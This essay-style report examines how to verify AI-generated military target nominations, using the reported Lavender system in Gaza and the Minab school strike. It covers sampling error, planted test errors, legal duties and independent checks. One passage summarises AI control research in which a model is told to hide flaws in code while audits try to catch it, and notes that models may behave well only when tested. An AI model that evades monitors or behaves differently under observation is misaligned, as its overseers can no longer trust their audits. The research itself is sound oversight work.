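The size of the queue makes little difference as long as it is much larger than the sample. The labour matters more. If a thorough check takes four hours, a headquarters with 20 reviewers working 12-hour shifts on nothing else would need five days for 300 checks and 50 days for 3,000. It could realistically rule out an error rate of several per cent, but hardly one in a thousand. Even that lower rate would mean five wrong nominations a day if the headquarters received 5,000 daily.

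A bigger sample doesn't help with errors that the analysts cannot detect. If they check a building against the same outdated database that the software used, *d* is zero for buildings whose use has changed, and 3,000 clean checks provide no information about them.

### How a sample reportedly authorised Lavender

+972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation with Local Call, draws on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who served in the Gaza war. By their account, the Lavender system rates almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they are to belong to the military wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Its developers trained it on data about known members, and it looks for people who resemble them. A book by the head of Unit 8200, the intelligence unit involved, describes a similar machine and gives examples of what might raise a rating, such as belonging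 to a WhatsApp group with a known militant or changing phones every few months.

In earlier wars, officers proposed killing only senior commanders in their homes, and they had to build a case against each one. After the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, the officers said, the military decided to treat every member of Hamas's military wing as a target, regardless of rank. It had not routinely tracked the junior members, so it used Lavender to find them.

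About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had selected and found that it had correctly identified affiliation with Hamas in 90% of cases. The military then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the underlying intelligence or the reasons for each choice. Four of the six officers said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people.

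One officer, identified only as B., said he spent about 20 seconds on each person and handled dozens a day. He checked only that the person was a man. The military wings had no women, so if Lavender marked a woman, it was probably a mistake. Another officer said that "mistakes were treated statistically".

A mistake could have severe consequences because the military often struck people at home, where their families were. Two officers said that in the first weeks they were allowed to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant. The Guardian's *‘The machine did it coldly’* (2024), which drew on the same testimony, reports that this limit varied and was at one point as low as five.

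The military rejected much of this account in a statement that The Guardian published as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024). It denied using AI to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives it could attack. It also said that Israeli directives require analysts to examine each target independently, and that it assesses the expected civilian harm separately for each strike.

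Some of the evidence against the denial comes from the military. +972 Magazine obtained a recording and slides of a 2023 lecture by the head of Unit 8200's data science and AI centre. He described a machine that finds dangerous people by their similarity to known militants, and said that his unit ranked the results and set the threshold for attack. He also stressed that people make the final decisions.

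Later reporting makes the 20-second reviews look less typical. *Israel Built An ‘AI Factory’ For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza* (Dwoskin, 2024), a Washington Post investigation republished by the NZ Herald, reports that analysts took between three minutes and five hours to vet a recommendation. That range covers both buildings suggested by the Gospel system and people marked by Lavender, so the five-hour reviews may have been of buildings.

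Kahn and colleagues cite this investigation in a footnote when they call the account of seconds-long decisions "likely incorrect". They suggest Israel's use of Lavender reflected how much confidence its commanders required. But the same investigation supports parts of the earlier account. Two people told the Post that the military had required two pieces of human intelligence to confirm a Lavender prediction and cut this to one at the start of the war. A soldier said some poorly trained colleagues attacked people without corroborating the prediction, and another person said that at certain times the only requirement was that the target was male.

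The soldiers' accounts of what happened and the military's account of its directives can both be true, since staff under pressure may not follow a directive. The evidence suggests that reviews varied between units and over time and that some were extremely brief, but it doesn't show how common the brief ones were. Both investigations relied heavily on unnamed sources, some of whom may have spoken to both newsrooms, so the accounts of the male-only check may not be independent. Wood, Robbins and colleagues note in *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) that most public information about Lavender comes from reporters' interviews with Israeli analysts. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* says that outsiders cannot fully judge the claims without access to the military's systems.

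### What 90% could mean for 37,000 people

Suppose, for illustration, that the staff checked 300 people and found 30 errors. The error rate in the sample is 10%, but another random sample would probably give a slightly different figure. The 95% confidence interval, the range of error rates reasonably compatible with this result, runs from about 7% to 14%. If it applied to all 37,000 people, roughly 2,600 to 5,100 of them would have been marked by mistake. (These are people on the list, not people killed.)

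A sample of 900 with 90 errors would narrow the range to about 8% to 12%, or 3,000 to 4,500 people. The military could have narrowed the range this way with more work, but precision was probably not the main problem.

More fundamentally, it is unclear what the staff counted as correct. They reportedly checked for affiliation with Hamas, which runs a government as well as a military wing. One officer asked whether someone who helps Hamas without a salary, or who used to belong to it, counts as an operative. A person who worked with the data science team said the training data included civil defence workers. If the staff who checked the sample used a similarly loose definition, they could have marked a civilian as a correct identification.

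The Guardian reports that American and Israeli estimates before the war put Hamas's military wing at about 25,000 to 30,000 members, which helps test the 90% accuracy figure. If 90% of the 37,000 people Lavender marked were militants, it had found 33,300. Even if it had found every member of the military wing, they would make up at most 30,000 of the 37,000, or 81%. This doesn't prove the 90% wrong, because the estimates are rough and members of Islamic Jihad might account for the difference. But it would be surprising if a system with a 10% error rate missed almost nobody.

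The staff may also have missed errors. If they caught only half, the true error rate in the illustration would be 20%, or about 7,400 people. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools used by the Israeli military in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. An analyst who checks a name against faulty data may confirm a false match.

Confirming that a person belongs to Hamas leaves other claims unchecked. The officers said the military tracked people through their phones, but a militant might have given his phone to his son or brother. A sample that tests only for Hamas membership cannot show how often someone else is carrying a listed person's phone, or who else is in the house.

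### Why the sample does not cover the next person

An average error rate helps predict the number of mistakes in a long list, but it is a poor guide to whether a particular person on the list was marked by mistake. Suppose that Lavender marks 1,000 people and is wrong about 100. In one group of 900, it is wrong 5% of the time, which makes 45 errors. The other 100 people share a name and nickname with a known militant or use a phone that once belonged to one, and it is wrong about 55 of them. The average error rate is 10%, but the chance that the person under review was wrongly marked is either 5% or 55%, and the officer can find out which only by looking at the case.

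The officers who defended Lavender gave reasons for relying on the average. One said that in war there was no time to investigate every junior militant. B. said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. He may have been right about grieving soldiers, but the staff could not tell from the sample unless they had also measured how often human analysts were wrong about similar people.

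A fixed allowance for civilian deaths has the same problem, because one number for a whole category cannot settle whether the deaths in each case are proportionate. Sarah Harrison, a former US Defense Department lawyer, told the Guardian that 15 civilian deaths might be proportionate on some occasions but definitely not on others.

The average also stops applying when the threshold changes. B. said that on days without enough targets, the military attacked people with lower ratings. The next table uses invented numbers to show what can happen if people with lower ratings are less likely to be militants.

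| Group | People marked | Marked by mistake | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the original threshold | 20,000 | 2,000 | 10% |
| Added by the lower threshold | 17,000 | 6,800 | 40% |
| Everyone now on the list | 37,000 | 8,800 | 24% |

B. said that the number of people marked changed all the time, and that when officers defined a Hamas operative more broadly, the machine began to select police officers and civil defence workers. A sample taken before that change would still show a 10% error rate, which could be calculated correctly without reflecting the broader definition. The 90% accuracy figure therefore may not apply to the list of 37,000.

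The population can change even if the threshold stays the same. According to the investigation in the NZ Herald, frequent changes of address and phone number could raise a person's rating. In peacetime such changes may suggest that someone is hiding, but in a war many civilians flee their homes and lose or share their phones. If Lavender's developers did not adjust for this, its ratings would have become less accurate as the war displaced more people.

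Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, describe a similar problem for AI agents, which choose their own sources and tools and carry memory from one task to the next. Testers must be able to define the range of possible behaviour well enough for a sample to represent it, but an agent that keeps memory may behave differently a week later even if no one has changed its software. The paper suggests setting conditions under which test evidence expires. For a system like Lavender, a new threshold, new training data or a mass evacuation could each require a new sample before anyone relied on the old error rate again.

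### Recording what reviewers reject

The reported Lavender sample measured the software's errors, but a headquarters also needs to know how many of those errors its officers catch. Shoker and Dorsey, in *Testing the Limits*, argue that governments should test the whole system that turns an output into a decision, including the data, the screen, the operators, the chain of command and the pace of work. They also criticise a Pentagon claim that an AI assistant cut the time needed to validate information about civilians by 97% in an Army exercise, because faster validation is not necessarily more accurate.

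The easiest thing to measure is how often each reviewer rejects a name. If 10% of names are wrong, a reviewer who handles 50 a day will see five errors on an average day, and the chance of seeing none is about 0.5%. A reviewer who approves all 50 is therefore almost certainly letting errors through, and a supervisor can find this out by counting rejections.

A reviewer's rejection rate doesn't show how many of the rejected nominations were wrong. Suppose two reviewers each receive 1,000 nominations, of which 100 are wrong. The first rejects 80 wrong ones and 20 correct ones. The second rejects 100 at random, of which about ten are wrong. Both reject 10% of their nominations, but the first catches about eight times as many errors.

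Reviewers should therefore record the reason for each rejection and, ideally, what they checked before each approval. If a reviewer writes "image shows a different building", a second analyst can test that claim. In the process B. described, the only reason recorded for rejections at that stage would have been that the person was a woman. A supervisor reading the log would have seen that the check could not catch a man marked by mistake. Such records, with the time spent on each name, could also settle much of the dispute about Lavender.

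Reviewers need to be able to keep honest records without being penalized for them. If commanders rank reviewers by their rejection rates, reviewers can reach any required rate by rejecting borderline nominations. Reviewers also have a reason to reject fewer nominations when commanders shout for more targets, as B. said they did. Supervisors can reduce both problems by giving a random sample of approvals and rejections to a second analyst who doesn't know the first decision.

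### Planting wrong nominations in the queue

A headquarters can measure the reviewers' detection rate more directly by adding nominations it knows to be wrong. The reviewers know that such tests exist but cannot tell which nominations are tests. If they catch 30 of 40, they have caught 75% of the test errors, and the 95% confidence interval for their detection rate on errors of the same kind is about 60% to 86%. Narrowing that interval to about five percentage points either way would take nearly 300 tests.

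Even a rough detection rate helps estimate how many errors the reviewers miss. Suppose they also catch 60 real errors in a month. At a detection rate of 75%, there were probably about 80 errors, so the reviewers missed about 20. If the true rate could be anything from 60% to 86%, they missed between 10 and 40. If the analysts who checked the clean sample of 300 are as good as the reviewers in the test, the same range raises the sample's 1% limit to between 1.2% and 1.7%.

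Airports have long tested baggage screeners in a similar way. *Threat image projection* software adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. After the screener responds, the software reveals that the object was a test, and supervisors receive a record of hits and misses. Screeners also get practice finding objects they would otherwise almost never see.

That practice matters because people miss objects more often when they are rare. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner reported an experiment in which volunteers searched cluttered images for tools. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in 100 did. In 2013 Wolfe and other colleagues found the same tendency in newly trained American airport screeners. Some of these misses seem to be hasty responses rather than failures to see.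 Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff reported in 2007 that the effect largely disappeared when volunteers could correct their previous answer.

Reviewers of nominations may face similar conditions. If 20 of 1,000 nominations are wrong, a reviewer can go through dozens without meeting one and come to expect that the next will be fine. Adding 40 wrong nominations as tests would triple the errors to 60 in 1,040. This might make reviewers more alert while the tests continue, but the headquarters could not assume the same detection rate after stopping them. The headquarters could also give reviewers a short time to withdraw an approval. The comparison is only partial, because finding a knife in an image is a different task from noticing that a file omits a school.

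The planted errors also have to resemble real ones. If staff make them by typing the wrong coordinates, they will learn only how often reviewers notice wrong coordinates. Staff could build better tests from past mistakes, changing the names and leaving the decisive evidence where a careful reviewer could find it. They should also add some nominations known to be correct, because reviewers could catch all 40 wrong ones by rejecting everything. A separate control has to stop any planted nomination that a reviewer approves from becoming a strike order.

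Forty tests at 14.4 minutes each would take 9.6 hours, or 4% of the 240 hours that the 20 reviewers have in a day. The headquarters would learn how its own staff perform on its own files, which it cannot learn from the automation bias experiments with cadets and volunteers.

AI researchers can plant errors more easily because they can instruct a model to be wrong. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) reports two tests in which one model had to defend a wrong answer to a second model. The second model rejected most of these defences. No people took part, so the tests don't measure how often human reviewers would detect such errors.

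### Checks that the system cannot predict

Zhang and colleagues are mainly interested in how someone can accept a claim without understanding the system that made it. They draw on *interactive proofs*, a method from computer science in which a powerful prover makes a claim and a weaker verifier tests it with questions. The verifier chooses the questions partly at random so the prover cannot prepare for them.

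One of their examples is checking a large matrix multiplication. A matrix is a table of numbers, and suppose someone claims that multiplying matrix A by matrix B gives matrix C. The verifier could repeat the whole calculation, but it is much quicker to choose a random column *r* of zeros and ones and test whether

A × (B × r) = C × r.

If C is correct, this always holds. If C is wrong, at least half of the possible columns reveal it, so a false claim passes one check at most half the time. The chance that it passes five independent checks is at most

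0.5⁵ ≈ 0.03, or 3%.

This bound applies to each false claim separately, unlike the average from the Lavender sample. It also holds even if the prover is trying to deceive, as long as the prover cannot predict the columns. A prover that knew them in advance could construct a wrong answer that passed all five.

Adding checks also makes it more likely that a correct claim will be rejected, because people make mistakes when checking and the protocol that Zhang and colleagues propose rejects a claim after a single failure. If a correct claim passes each check 95% of the time, each check has a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting it.

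| Number of checks | Chance that a false claim passes them all | Chance that a correct claim passes them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 95% |
| 5 | 3% | 77% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 60% |

With five checks, the reviewer would wrongly reject nearly a quarter of the correct claims. Zhang and colleagues show that a person with limited time can sometimes do better with several small checks than with one large one, but only if each small check is sufficiently easier to do reliably.

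A headquarters could make its checks similarly unpredictable. For the supposed drone workshop, a reviewer might ask for the original image from a randomly chosen day, trace a randomly chosen report to its source, or look up the building in a randomly chosen outside directory. Staff who prepare nominations would then have to get the whole file right, because any part of it might be checked. By contrast, everyone knew what the male-only check would be, and repeating it five times would not have caught any man marked by mistake.

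The headquarters cannot assume that the 3% figure applies to its own checks. The bound of one-half comes from matrix mathematics, and nobody can show that looking at a random image exposes half of all false nominations. The checks would also have to be independent, because five that rely on the same outdated record are no better than one.

### Checking the riskier nominations more often

When analysts check a simple random sample of nominations, they spend most of their effort on routine cases. With *risk-weighted sampling*, they check nominations more often when there is more reason to doubt them, for example because the newest image is old or a critic has raised an objection. They find more errors for the same effort, but they have to correct for the uneven selection when they estimate the overall error rate.

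Suppose 100 of 1,000 nominations look risky and 900 look routine. Analysts check 80 of the risky ones and find 16 errors, and check 90 of the routine ones and find one. They checked 80% of the risky group, so its 16 errors suggest a total of 20. They checked only 10% of the routine group, so its one error suggests a total of about ten. The estimated error rate for the whole queue is therefore 30 in 1,000, or 3%. The error rate among the checked nominations is higher, at 17 in 170, or 10%, because analysts checked a larger share of the risky group.

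The routine part of that estimate is fragile because it depends on one error. If the analysts had found no errors in their 90 routine checks, the 95% upper confidence limit would still have been 27 errors among the 900. A headquarters that stopped checking routine nominations would have no such limit, so every group of nominations needs some chance of being checked.

Alignment researchers use a version of this method to supervise models that might be trying to cause harm. In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues studied a strong model that wrote computer programs and might hide flaws in them. A weaker, trusted model rated how suspicious each program was, and human auditors used their limited time to check the most suspicious ones. The strong model might behave well whenever it recognised a test, so the researchers instructed it to attack as cleverly as it could and measured how often the audits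 caught it.

Some researchers adjust the level of caution continuously instead of relying on an initial sample. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, have several weaker overseers score each action that an AI agent proposes against a cautious alternative, such as doing nothing. The agent's preferred action loses points in proportion to the overseers' concern, multiplied by a caution setting λ. After each action, the system updates that setting by the rule

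new λ = old λ + η(loss − α),

where the loss is 1 if the action caused harm and 0 if it did not, α is the highest acceptable rate of harm and η controls the size of the adjustment. With α at 1%, one harmful action raises λ by 0.99η and each harmless one lowers it by 0.01η, so it takes 99 harmless actions to cancel the effect of one harmful action. Overman and Bayati prove that the average rate of harm settles at or below the target, even if conditions change, provided that enough caution eventually prevents harm. In their tests on programming tasks and text-based games, the measured rates were close to the targets.

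Adjusting the caution setting after each action would handle a changed threshold or population better than a single sample taken two weeks into a war. But it limits only the average loss, so it gives no assurance about the next action, and it responds to harm only after the harm has happened. It also requires someone to observe the loss after each action. A headquarters often cannot establish whom it killed, and if it recorded those strikes as harmless, the formula would lower the caution setting after each one.

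## Deciding when an unverified nomination may still be approved

Some doubt about a target remains after every check, and the approver must still decide whether to reject the nomination, wait for more evidence, or approve it because the process behind it is sound. A command can also decide in advance that software may nominate only the kinds of target that people can check. The law of war limits all of these choices, because an attacker has a duty to verify the target.

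### The duty to verify

The central rule is Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. It requires those who plan or decide upon an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is military. It also requires forces to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. Jean-François Queguiner, writing in the International Review of the Red Cross, treats the article as the primary source for the precautions an attacker must take.

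By June 2025, 175 states had ratified the Protocol, according to Wikiwand's *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. The United States, Iran and Pakistan signed but never ratified it, and Israel, India and Turkey have not signed it. The treaty therefore binds neither the United States in its campaign against Iran nor Israel in Gaza. But the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) lists the same precautions as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty.

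Whether an unverified nomination may be approved depends largely on what "feasible" means. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) cites a related weapons treaty that defines it as whatever is practically possible in the circumstances, including humanitarian and military considerations. One state's declaration on the Protocol, in a collection published by WIPO (the UN's intellectual property agency), ties the word to the information and means available at the time.

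Better technology can therefore make the duty stricter. Shoker and Dorsey argue that a force with the means to take additional precautions may have to meet a higher standard. Human Rights Watch adds that a force cannot create its own time pressure and then use it as an excuse. On this view, a headquarters that chose to generate 5,000 nominations a day could not defend a careless approval by saying that its reviewers had 2.9 minutes for each nomination.

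The Pentagon accepts a duty to verify in its Law of War Manual. According to the Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision*, the Pentagon questioned in earlier editions whether forces should presume civilian status in cases of doubt, reasoning that this would demand more certainty than war allows. It changed the text in 2023. Its general counsel, Caroline Krass, explained in the Lieber Institute's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual* (2023) that personnel must presume a person or object is protected unless the available information indicates a military objective, and must take feasible precautions to verify that it is one. Krass added that commanders may still act "at the speed of relevance" on good-faith assessments of the information they have.

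This wording creates a problem for software nominations because a marker and a high score on a screen are themselves information that indicates a military objective. If they are enough to overcome the presumption, the presumption offers little protection against the software's mistakes. Most of the protection must then come from the separate duty to take feasible precautions.

Directive 3000.09, a Pentagon policy on autonomy in weapons, requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not specify when someone must exercise that judgement, and it covers weapon systems, whereas Maven recommends targets to people. The boundary between the two is disputed because there is no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means, as Tan (2026) points out in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*.

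The Pentagon's newest targeting doctrine, which it approved in April 2026 but did not publish, gives software a larger role. Bloomberg saw the text, and NDTV carried its report as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The drafters expect a move from systems in which people initiate actions to ones in which AI initiates them and people monitor. They call for clear ethical guidelines but do not supply any. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

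### Whether relying on a tested system counts as verifying

Suppose thorough tests found the targeting software right in 98% of cases. Lawyers disagree about whether an approver who accepts one of its nominations has done everything feasible to verify the target, partly because they disagree about who must verify it.

Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, argues that Article 57 requires an analysis but does not require a human to perform it. Autonomous systems may one day do it as well as people, or better. His argument concerns weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. If he is right about those, an officer could presumably rely on software that only makes recommendations.

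The ICRC disagrees. In a 2019 paper that Jensen quotes, it says that the people who plan, decide on and carry out attacks must make context-specific judgements, and that AI systems, including decision-support systems, must enable them to do so. The British government took a third position that year, arguing that human control comes from the combined effect of safeguards throughout a weapon's development and use.

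*Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) reports broad agreement that the law allows people to rely on automated tools, within limits. But states have not settled whether decision-support systems need the legal review that Article 36 of the Protocol requires for new weapons, so software that recommends targets could enter service without that review.

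Even on Jensen's reading, a good test record doesn't seem to be enough. Like a spot check, it gives an average, whereas the duty concerns the particular target. If a recent image of the supposed drone workshop is available and takes a minute to open, checking it is feasible, whatever the software's success rate elsewhere. If nobody can obtain further evidence in time, the test record may be the best support available, and its quality becomes crucial. Human Rights Watch argues that the attacker must be able to foresee how a system will perform in the actual circumstances of its use. It warns that tests provide incomplete evidence and that data from one war may be a poor guide to another.

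### Rejecting, waiting, approving or restricting

It is tempting to look for one level of certainty above which an approver may say yes. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, argue that a single threshold does not reflect how forces choose targets. A simple calculation shows why it might vary. Let *p* be the probability that a nomination is correct, *B* the benefit of striking a real target and *H* the harm of striking a wrong one. On average, approval does more good than harm when

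pB > (1 − p)H, or p > H / (B + H).

If a wrong strike does nine times as much harm as a correct one does good, the approver needs to be more than 90% sure. If it does 99 times as much harm, the approver needs to be more than 99% sure. This is why a building on a residential street should require more certainty than an isolated radar, since a mistake there would do more harm. The calculation does not replace the law, which forbids attacking civilians even when the expected good exceeds the expected harm.

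Rejecting an unverified nomination protects whoever is in the building and fits the presumption of protected status. But it also leaves real targets intact, and a missile launcher that is spared may fire that night. No nomination is completely certain, so an approver who rejected every doubtful one would approve nothing.

Waiting makes sense when new evidence is on its way and the target will still be there when it arrives. Suppose 100 nominations are each 90% likely to be correct, and images due tomorrow would expose eight of the ten wrong ones. If one in ten of the real targets leaves before then, waiting prevents eight wrong strikes and loses nine correct ones. If the targets are bunkers or fuel depots that cannot move, waiting prevents the same eight wrong strikes and loses almost no correct ones. An approver should therefore be far more willing to wait when the target is a building than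 when it is a vehicle. If nobody is collecting new evidence, waiting only makes the existing evidence more out of date.

Commanders already **approve on the record of the process** when they accept an agency's vote without examining the imagery themselves. This is fast, and a fixed procedure depends less on how tired or frightened one officer is. But a list of completed steps doesn't show whether any of them could have found the mistake.

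**Restricting machine nominations** means deciding in advance which targets software may nominate. Blanchard and Bruun describe how designers of autonomous weapons can limit the types of target, the length of an operation and the area it covers. Jensen gives the example of the Israeli Harpy NG, a drone that attacks enemy radars and can circle for up to nine hours over an area people have chosen. A command could apply similar limits to nominations. Software might nominate warships at sea and operating radars, whose signals a second sensor can confirm, while analysts would build the case for any building in a town or any person.

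The command would lose some of the software's benefit, since targets in towns are often the hardest to find by hand. An enemy who learned of the restriction could also move equipment into the excluded places. And the restriction works only if reviewers can observe whether a target belongs to the permitted class. If the class is "military compounds" and the software takes that label from an old database, a compound that has become a school will still qualify. Reviewers who confirm that an object is a radar also still don't know who lives next to it.

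### Why independence is worth more than another signature

An approver who relies on the process often sees several signatures and takes comfort from their number. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 nominations are wrong and that three checks each miss 30% of the wrong ones. If the checks are independent, the expected number that gets past all three is

20 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.54.

If they always miss the same ones, it is

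20 × 0.3 = 6.

The files would look the same in both cases, but the second arrangement lets through 11 times as many errors. Real checks are likely to fall between these extremes. Suppose that in a share *c* of cases the three checks succeed or fail together, perhaps because they consult the same database, and that otherwise they are independent. The expected number of wrong nominations that get through is then

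20 × (0.3c + 0.027(1 − c)).

| Arrangement | Wrong nominations approved, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| One check | 6 |
| Three independent checks | 0.54 |
| Three checks that act together in 10% of cases | 1.1 |
| Three checks that act together in half of cases | 3.3 |
| Three checks that always fail together | 6 |
| Four checks that always fail together | 6 |
| Three that always fail together, plus an independent one that misses 30% | 1.8 |
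| Three that always fail together, plus an independent one that misses 60% | 3.6 |

A one-in-ten chance that the checks act as one is enough to double the number of errors. If the existing three always fail together, a fourth of the same kind catches no more errors, so an independent check that catches only 40% of the remaining errors is more useful. A junior analyst with a different source may therefore help more than another senior officer reading the same file.

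Independent checks refuse more correct nominations than checks that always agree. If each of the three checks also refuses 5% of the 980 correct nominations, they will together refuse about 140 if they are independent and 49 if they always agree. A headquarters can reduce this number by reexamining nominations that a check refuses.

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note that militaries have made mistakes despite large staffs and rigorous processes, including NATO's bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and the American airstrike on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015. The Belgrade case falls near the bad end of the table. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, told Congress that none of the databases used to check the target had the embassy's correct location. Another officer consulting those databases would have found nothing wrong.

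A headquarters could give one reviewer a fresh source and have reviewers record their opinions before they see the software's score or each other's verdicts. Neither measure guarantees that the opinions are independent, because two sources may have a common origin.

### Where human control should sit

Commanders and Pentagon officials hold that a person's final authority is enough, because an identifiable officer makes the decision, can refuse and can face consequences, while the software only brings the information sooner. In June 2026, according to NDTV, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said a planned network of AI agents would keep human judgement at the centre of every targeting decision. Critics at a Washington hearing that September warned that targeting may become too fast for people to authenticate (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster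 than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

Michael Santoro, a professor of management at Santa Clara University, argues in an article for West Point's Modern War Institute that control belongs mainly at the design stage. In his example, soldiers see a white van after intelligence has linked a white van to a threat, and they have to judge it by its movements, timing and distance from known threats. Santoro argues that if those cues are systematic enough to guide a soldier, designers can in principle put them into a model, and that otherwise the soldier is relying on intuition under stress. He answers the objection that every battle is new by asking why a hurried person would handle an unfamiliar situation better than a model trained on extensive data.

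Every system has to balance missed threats against false alarms. Santoro wants doctrine, law and accountable leaders to set that balance in advance. Operators would then watch for signs that the whole system is failing, such as a drift in the pattern of engagements, rather than serve as the main safeguard on individual decisions. Everyone who designed, bought, tested or used the system would share responsibility in proportion to their fault.

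Santoro's argument is strongest when, as he assumes, the operator has no more information than the system and so has little basis for overruling it. But a soldier who knows that the local baker drives a white van has information that the model lacks, and so does a reviewer with a newer image. Monitoring for patterns would also miss a single wrong nomination that looks like all the others. Santoro and the commanders disagree about how often a person at the last stage can tell a wrong nomination from a correct one. A headquarters could measure that by planting wrong nominations in the queue.

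Shoker and Dorsey also want safeguards in place before use, but they put the burden of proof on states. Before deployment, a government should have to show that people and software working together at operational speed can comply with the law. Companies would have to disclose enough for governments to show this, and independent bodies would audit the results. Shoker and Dorsey point out that leading AI companies largely set their own safety standards, and that their tests of whether a model is safe to sell do not cover international law or military decision support.

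Santoro too asks for demonstrable evidence that a system makes the right trade-offs. It is harder to decide what to do while that evidence is missing, because no test fully reproduces a war and a state that waits for proof may face an enemy who doesn't wait. If the state uses the software anyway, civilians bear more of the risk that it performs badly, while holding back exposes the state's own forces to the risk of fighting without a tool that might have worked. Better measurements can clarify both risks, but choosing between them requires a value judgment.

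Human Rights Watch wants states to stop using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions until they have put safeguards in place. These include making the systems reliable and explainable, and keeping the speed and scale of operations within what users can mentally handle. It also objects to using statistical inference in place of the qualitative judgements that the law requires. Higher accuracy would not resolve that objection, because Human Rights Watch shares Jensen's concern that the analysis be done well but also wants a person to really do it.

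Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects specifically to generative AI, which she considers too inaccurate for targeting at any level of human oversight because it fabricates outputs and performs poorly in situations unlike its training data. She calls the distinction between decision-support systems and autonomous weapons superficial in practice, because the human reviewer in a decision-support system is prone to automation bias. She argues that if a company thinks its model is too unreliable for autonomous weapons, the model is also too unreliable to recommend targets.

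Khlaaf says that such models are often only about 50% accurate, but she cites no targeting test for the figure, and accuracy varies with the model and the task. Her comparison with autonomous weapons also depends on how well people review the output. Suppose a model gets 100 of 1,000 targets wrong. If reviewers catch 90 of the errors, ten remain, whereas an autonomous weapon using the same model would act on all 100. If reviewers catch none, the result is the same as with the autonomous weapon. Khlaaf, Shoker and Dorsey all doubt the present systems. Shoker and Dorsey accept that a state could possibly show its system to be fit for use, while Khlaaf expects fabricated outputs to persist because these models are probabilistic.

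### When nobody can grade a model's output

An AI developer has similar choices when a model produces something that nobody can grade, such as a long argument that a new training method is safe. The developer loses little by rejecting one output that was wanted only for training, as with the clips that Christiano and colleagues discarded. But a developer who discards every output that is hard to grade will get no feedback on the hardest tasks.

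The developer can also wait for an experiment or a better evaluation method. Waiting doesn't risk letting a target such as a missile launcher escape, though a competitor may release its product first. Waiting is less useful if the argument concerns a future system that nobody can test yet.

Accepting a model's output because the model has done well on other tasks is like approving a nomination because the process that produced it has a good record. The model's record comes from tasks that people could grade, and the model may do worse on tasks they couldn't grade. Adding AI graders built from the same model may help no more than adding officers who consult the same database.

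Finally, the developer can restrict the model to work that someone can check, such as mathematical proofs that a computer can verify step by step. This is the most reliable choice for the tasks it covers, but it excludes much of the alignment research that developers hope to delegate, including the fuzzy judgements that Bowkis and colleagues describe. A developer who wants the model's help with that research has to accept some work that nobody has verified.

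## Which checks would have caught the Minab school error

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, US missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran. Central Command had targeted the building as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the Iranian force that answers to the supreme leader. We now know the building was a school, so we can ask which of the checks described so far would have revealed that.

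Most detailed counts put the death toll at a little over 150. Bloomberg's investigation, which the Los Angeles Times republished, reported more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. Drop Site News, whose findings appear in WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026), counted at least 156, including 120 children and 26 teachers. A report by the Spanish news agency EFE, in ABC Color's *Minab sigue de duelo nueve meses después del ataque* (2026), lists 120 pupils, 26 staff, nine parents and a worker from a nearby clinic, for a total of 156.

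Iranian figures are higher and don't agree with one another. Tehran Times' *Minab hosts Women’s Day rally commemorating Shajareh Tayyebeh School victims* gives 168 as the authorities' final toll for everyone killed. Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* cites Iranian state media for at least 168 children and 14 teachers, so someone may have mistaken the total for the number of children. Human Rights Watch (2026) matched some names on lists of the dead with details on body bags and caskets, which independently supports part of the count.

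### From naval compound to target

Satellite images described by Straight Arrow News show the school building and the IRGC base in one compound in 2013. By 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance. Bloomberg says the walls and entrances were finished in 2017. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a soccer pitch and play markings on the ground. The main military intelligence database still classified the site as an IRGC facility.

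The analyst's 2019 note about these changes never reached that database. An analyst who records a doubt may reasonably assume that the people choosing targets will see it. In a July letter to the Pentagon, Senator Tim Kaine (2026) asked what formal procedures analysts have for reporting concerns about a target, and why the school had stayed on the list for years.

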